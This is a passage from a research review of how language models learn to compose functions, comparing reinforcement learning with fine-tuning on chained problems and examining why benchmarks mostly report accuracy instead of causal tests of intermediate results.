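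He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small study of tool use, where a model turns a request into calls to software functions. The harder requests needed several calls, but the calls ran in parallel and none needed another's result, so the study is evidence about making several calls at once more than about composition.

### Joining ordinary problems

Composed practice doesn't require new problems. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, made it by joining problems from an existing mathematics dataset. They name the first answer, replace a number in the second problem with a variable, and state how the two are related:

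```
Let X be the sum of the values of n for which |2n - 7| = 3.       X = 5 + 2 = 7
Y is 6 less than X.                                               Y = 1
Simplify 2((5p + Y) - 2p × 4) + (4 - 1 ÷ 3)(6p - 9).              16p - 31
```

The second problem originally had a 1 in place of Y, so its answer stays the same and nobody has to solve it again.

One reason to join easy problems into harder ones is that models run out of useful problems. During reinforcement learning on the original 12,000 problems, a 4-billion-parameter model came to solve about 75% of them in every attempt, which left only about 3,000 to learn from.

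The researchers then tested models on chains of three problems, after reinforcement learning on either the original problems or pairs:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are large gains on chains longer than any used in the reinforcement learning, as in Yuan's experiment but with real mathematics. Better accuracy on the individual problems could in principle explain them. For the smallest model, a rise from 74% to 89% on each problem would be enough, because 0.74³ is about 40% and 0.89³ is about 70%. A rise that large seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same model's average on separate mathematics tests rose by only 3.6 percentage points, although those tests are much harder. The model may also have become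 used to the "Y is 6 less than X" format.

Xu and colleagues ran two useful comparisons on the smallest model, with 12,000 training prompts in each case. These are the averages over six ordinary tests, which don't contain joined problems:

| Training prompts | Average |
|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1% |
| Two problems side by side, with no link | 24.8% |
| Joined problems, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
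| Joined problems | 30.3% |

Putting two problems in a prompt lowered performance, so the link between them seems to matter. The third row is less informative than it looks, because supplying the first answer leaves a single problem that the model may already solve easily. This removes the extra difficulty along with the need to compose.

There is better evidence that the models used the link, since only 0.43% of the analysed attempts reached the right final answer with a wrong value for X. Training on longer chains wasn't always better. Starting directly with triples gave an average of 29.8%, slightly below pairs. Moving from single problems to pairs and then triples gave 36.4%, but involved more training overall.

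### Why copying correct answers works less well

In Yuan's experiment, rejection fine-tuning on pairs worked much less well than reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a plausible reason in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings. Given the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", it can shorten a string in two steps:

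```
bae  ->  bc  ->  a
```

The model had seen chains of single steps in pretraining. The researchers then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. After several thousand rounds of reinforcement learning, the model increasingly went from "bae" to "a" directly, treating two functions as one.

The starting model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Qwen3-4B improved similarly at simplifying logic circuits.

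Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. It trains the model to copy every step of a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened not to spoil the result. Reinforcement learning uses failed attempts as well. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successful attempts and 9 of 12 failed ones. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the shortcut from half of its examples, whereas reinforcement learning makes it less likely because it is more common in the failures.

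Supervised training can still teach composition. Ramesh's transformers learned to handle thousands of new chains after ordinary training on a small share of them, and Krishnamurthy's two-part examples were supervised as well. He and colleagues gave a model correct step-by-step solutions written by a program, and it did well on sequences of familiar length. Its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, where reinforcement learning did better.

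### Which combinations come first

Most of these studies make a task harder by adding steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied how the steps fit together separately from the number of steps. They trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. The models then solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

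To test new combinations without adding length, the researchers removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number extensions, from the training data. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns correctly. Before training, it could write such expressions but seldom did so for puzzles that needed them.

Some patterns were much harder than others, even with the same number of steps. The table covers four-number expressions whose last operation is a division, and shows how often an expression was correct when the model used that shape:

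| Shape | Example | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B) / (C - D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | (A × B - C) / D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | A / (B - C / D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The models generally learned balanced shapes first and right-heavy ones last. Balanced shapes have an advantage because their longest chain is two operations instead of three. Park and colleagues attribute the difference between the other two shapes to the need to look ahead. To write the right-heavy expression 8 / (3 - 8/3) = 24, a model has to write "8 /" before it has written the divisor that makes the result 24.

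The paper calls the difficulty with right-heavy shapes a fundamental bottleneck for models that write from left to right. Its own comparison makes that doubtful, because supervised fine-tuning led to a different order of learning in the same kind of model. The gap between right-heavy and left-heavy shapes also nearly closed in the larger models, and with subtraction as the last operation, the largest model did slightly better on right-heavy shapes (86%) than on left-heavy ones (84%). The difficulty may depend more on which solutions a small model happens to find during reinforcement learning.

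The researchers had to build their own puzzles to see this. The usual method picks numbers and operations at random, which can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A / (B - C / D) in only one. It also makes multiplication and division about a tenth as likely as addition and subtraction. If Yuan's Countdown puzzles were made with a similar method, the transfer from strings may have been mostly to sums and differences.

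Park and colleagues found a similar preference in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which writes computer-checked proofs. Among proofs that split into two parts, 35% of the model's supervised training examples had most of the work in the second part, compared with 29% of the model's own proofs of the same statements after reinforcement learning. The researchers couldn't test the model just before reinforcement learning, so supervised training may have caused some of the change.

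## Why do many composition studies report accuracy alone?

Accuracy is easy to measure, even on models whose developers keep the weights secret. Testing whether an answer depends on an intermediate result is much harder. It usually requires access to the model's internals, a list of the intermediate results the model might use, and an altered version of each question with a known answer. Few benchmarks supply these, so most benchmark papers score only what models write.

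This table compares nine benchmark papers with three studies of how models use intermediate results. All twelve score the final answer.

| Paper | Parts scored separately | Written steps checked | Internal values decoded | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxton and colleagues | On average | No | No | No |
| Hupkes and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Press and colleagues | For each question | No | No | No |
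| Dziri and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| DafnyCOMP | No | No | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues, *Playing Psychic* | On average | Only their structure | No | No |
| Chen, Bucur and colleagues | No | Variables at two points | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues, on letter grids | No | Written rules | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues, *CodeWalk* | For each bug, otherwise on average | No | No | No |
| *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* | No | No | Yes | No |
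| Khandelwal and Pavlick | For each question | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | No | Only their format | No | Yes |

None of the nine benchmark papers decodes an intermediate result from a model's vectors or changes one to see what happens. Four of the papers score the parts, but only the results from Press and colleagues and from the bug-repair tasks in *CodeWalk* can show whether a model solved the parts of a particular question. The nine papers were selected because they are well known or recent, so they can't show what share of all studies report accuracy alone.

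An average score can leave even basic questions open. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) combines up to four graph problems in one task. When models solved the tasks by writing code, the average over 15 models fell from 58.2% on single problems to 38.2% on combinations of four. The independence baseline from that average is 0.582⁴, or about 11%, so the models seem to do far better than expected. But the average could hide large differences between models. Suppose there were only two:

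```
               1 problem    4 problems, if errors are independent
Model A          96.4%               86.4%
Model B          20.0%                0.2%
average          58.2%               43.3%
```

Now the observed 38.2% is slightly below the baseline. The two averages can't tell us whether combining the problems made them harder.

### What the surveys say

In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of benchmarks, including SCAN, PCFG SET and several image benchmarks. They conclude that the field mostly tests whether models behave systematically, although many papers present such tests as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument was about representations. They chose influential examples and did not try to cover everything, so they give no percentage either.

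They also found that many benchmarks test a weaker kind of behaviour than they seem to. They use three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994 for sentences, which translate fairly easily to functions:

- **Weak:** the combination is new, but each function appears in a position where the model has seen it before.
- **Quasi-systematic:** the same, but with chains nested inside other chains.
- **Strong:** a function appears in a position where the model has never seen it.

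By this standard, SCAN's random split probably tests only the weak level. Even with 98% of the data held out, the simpler test commands appeared in the training data about eight times each on average. The four new pairs in PCFG SET also seem to test the weak level, because the model has probably seen each function in most of its test positions. In Ramesh's experiment, moving just one function to an unfamiliar position made accuracy collapse, which shows why the level matters.

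Low scores can also mislead. In COGS, a 2020 benchmark, models turn English sentences into logical formulas. A later version, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed the numbering of their variables, without changing what any formula means. The same kinds of models then did much better on new sentence structures, so some of their earlier failures came from the notation.

Vegner and colleagues compare this to a problem in animal psychology. Researchers tested whether animals understood "same" and "different" by having them match pairs of shapes. Later experiments showed that some animals solved such tasks by responding to how varied a set of items was, which did not require comparing relations, so their scores did not measure whether they understood the two concepts.

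Despite the problems with accuracy, a 2024 survey suggests that researchers don't yet trust methods for looking inside models enough to prefer them. The survey, *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* by McCurdy and colleagues, asked researchers in the field about "compositional behaviour", defined as getting a whole input right given that the model gets its parts right. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, the respondents agreed that current ways of analysing representations are insufficient for evaluating models, but were divided on whether behavioural tests are sufficient. They also overwhelmingly agreed that existing language models fall short on compositional generalisation.

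That may be one reason so many papers report only accuracy. The survey collected opinions, though, and did not measure what respondents do in their own studies. Vegner and colleagues also object to the survey's definition because it leaves out the training data. Under that definition, a model that has memorised every answer would count as behaving compositionally.

### What makes causal tests difficult?

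**Closed models.** Activation patching requires access to a model's internal vectors, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide for their main models. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a much smaller compositionality gap in o4-mini than in GPT-4o, but could only say the cause was hard to guess. o4-mini might reason better, or it might use external tools.

Fang and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-5.6-Sol's proofs about chains of functions. Among the proofs that failed verification, 55% of those with two functions and 70% of those with three had errors both in the code that calls the functions in order and elsewhere in the program. This shows where the errors were, but not whether the model lost track of what one function guarantees to the next.

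**Several valid intermediate results.** Nine of Khandelwal and Pavlick's 18 tasks have a second route to the answer that applies g first:

```
take the remainder after dividing by 20, then double:    891  ->    11  ->  22
double, then take the remainder after dividing by 40:    891  ->  1782  ->  22

drop the last letter, then reverse:     responsible -> responsibl  -> lbisnopser
reverse, then drop the first letter:    responsible -> elbisnopser -> lbisnopser
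```

A researcher who looks only for 11 would miss a model that goes through 1782. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for both, but they acknowledge that models may solve some of the tasks in ways they didn't consider.

Their decoding tools also identify only one token at a time, so the researchers had to exclude examples in which two relevant words start with the same token, such as "modern" and the Spanish "moderno". An expression like -10x - 23 takes several tokens, so it would be even harder to find.

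One reason is that Saxton's program works out the intermediate results but saves only the question and the answer. Russin and colleagues therefore had to write their own test problems to look for partial results. They kept the numbers small, partly to avoid negative numbers and carrying, so their findings cover much easier arithmetic than most of the dataset.

**Counterfactuals with known answers.** Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane needed one altered version per step for each of their 250 lookup questions, or 1,000 in total. Each had its own predicted answer, and a program checked them all.

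Some questions are badly suited to testing whether a model uses an intermediate result. One of Saxton's examples defines a function that subtracts 6, then asks whether 2 is a factor of both 2 and the function's value at 9. The intermediate result is 3, so the answer is "False". If an experimenter replaces the 3 with a 5, the answer should still be "False", so the test can't show whether the model used the 5. Replacing the 3 with a 4 should change the answer to "True", but random damage to the model could easily do that too.

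**Cost.** Suppose an experimenter patches one vector at a time, at every layer and every token of a 30-token prompt:

```
two-layer network:           2 × 30 =    60 runs for each pair of prompts
network with 96 layers:     96 × 30 = 2,880 runs for each pair of prompts
```

Each run of the larger network also takes far more computation, and finding an effect that depends on two vectors together would require many more runs. Khandelwal and Pavlick avoided the search by patching at a single fixed place. Their accuracy tests included a model with 405 billion parameters, but they examined the internals only of models with 3 to 13 billion.

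### When is accuracy enough?

Someone choosing a model to predict program outputs mainly wants to know how often it will be right. Unlike a patching experiment, accuracy on new programs of the relevant kind measures this directly.

Causal results may not carry over even to similar tasks. In Llama 3 (3B), "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double" left different traces of their intermediate results. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also warn that mathematics and code may work differently from their lookup questions.

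It is also unclear how much accuracy depends on how a model computes its answer. In the five models that Khandelwal and Pavlick examined, the strength of the intermediate signal explained between 8% and 45% of the variation in accuracy across tasks. They expect models that compute intermediate results to generalise better, but they didn't test this. Until someone does, benchmark designers have a fairly good reason to leave out tests of how models compute their answers.

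Behavioural tests have also exposed failures that decoding would have missed. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on a task that recombines hidden variables. The researchers could decode the variables from the network's vectors, but the network failed on new combinations. In another 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It was excellent at predicting the next turn, but it produced far fewer valid routes when the researchers forced it to take detours, because it had learned roads that don't exist.

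The weak point in this argument is the choice of new combinations. Researchers testing a commercial model can't rule out that similar combinations were in its training data, and Xu and colleagues consider this leakage too serious to ignore. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematic behaviour may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves. Randomly generated functions reduce the problem, but they make the test less like the work people want models to do. The taxi experiment also succeeded only because the researchers thought of detours, since nothing in the ordinary accuracy results showed that they were needed.

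Accuracy is enough to estimate how reliable a model is on a known kind of task. A paper that says its model "composes functions" also makes a claim about how the model gets its answers, and that claim needs more evidence.

### What would a better benchmark release?

The following question is adapted from one by Saxton and colleagues. It gives the four definitions on the left and asks for f(w(2)), where the original has the letter a in place of the 2:

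```
definition            value needed
x(g) = 9*g + 1        x(2)  = 19
q(c) = 2*c + 1        q(19) = 39
w(j) = q(x(j))        w(2)  = 39
f(i) = 3*i - 39       f(39) = 78
```

At present, the dataset would contain only the question and the 78. A benchmark that permits causal tests would have to release four more things:

| What to release | For this question | Does it work without the weights? |
|---|---|---|
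| Intermediate results, with their types | 19 and 39, both integers | Yes, for checking written steps |
| Questions and scores for each part | Calculate x(2), q(19) and f(39) | Yes |
| Matched counterfactuals with known targets | With x(g) = 9*g + 3, the values are 21, 43 and 90 | Partly |
| Control interventions | Make the same change in places where it shouldn't matter | Only for text edits |

**Intermediate results.** The list should include other valid routes. A model could combine the functions before using the 2:

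```
combine q and x:        w(j) = 18*j + 3        w(2) = 39,  without 19
combine f and q:     f(q(c)) = 6*c - 36        6*19 - 36 = 78,  without 39
combine all three:   f(w(j)) = 54*j - 30       54*2 - 30 = 78,  without either
```

The types specify what kind of answer is correct, such as an integer or a polynomial. A grading program could use them to accept both "3 + 18*j" and "18*j + 3", whereas Saxton's character-by-character scoring accepts only one of the two.

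Models also need to write their intermediate results in a format that a program can read. *Debugging code world models* (2026), for example, prompts the model to write the local variables as structured data at each step, alongside the current line of code. A program could compare each value with a real run.

Besides doing the three calculations, the model has to work out from "w(j) = q(x(j))" that x is applied before q. The benchmark should test this separately, for instance by asking which function to apply first. It should also test each of these steps several times with different wording, because a model that gets q(19) right once may not do so reliably.

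In a counterfactual test, an experimenter replaces the model's internal 19 with 21. If the model uses that value, its answer should change from 78 to 90. The question that supplies the 21 should have a different last function, as in the earlier patching example. With f(i) = 3*i - 30, that question's own answer is 33.

A model that combines q and x first never computes the 19, so this patch might do nothing. The benchmark should include a second target that replaces 39 with 43, which should again give 90. If neither patch works, the model may still have composed all three functions into 54*j - 30.

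Without the weights, a researcher can ask the altered question normally and check whether the model answers 90. A correct answer shows that the model can solve the question, but not that it uses the 21. The researcher can also change "19" to "21" in the model's written working and let it continue, although some companies hide that working or don't let users edit it. Text edits can give higher scores than patching, so the two kinds of result need separate columns.

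**Controls.** Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment on Qwen3-4B is a good model for these. The figures show how often each control changed the answer to the one being counted:

| Control | Result | Version for the question above |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the same vectors at a random position | 9% to 13% | Put the vectors for 21 at an unrelated word |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% | Put them after the 78 |
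| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% | Patch the 1 in 9*g + 1 to a 3 |
| Patch in a name missing from the prompt, and count how often it becomes the answer | 1% to 15% | Count how often the model just writes 21 |

The third control should succeed often, since it measures how well the model can follow the change at all. The last control needs some care in arithmetic. A name that is missing from the prompt has no correct continuation, but q can take any integer, so a patch from an unrelated question does have one. An answer that follows from the unrelated number would be evidence that the model used it.

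The program that generates the questions should be public too, because any fixed set will eventually end up in models' training data. Generating new questions needn't take much computing, since even the slowest of *CodeWalk*'s four areas took only about four hours. For clone equivalence, the *CodeWalk* program already runs both chains on every test input, so it could save the value that each function passes to the next.
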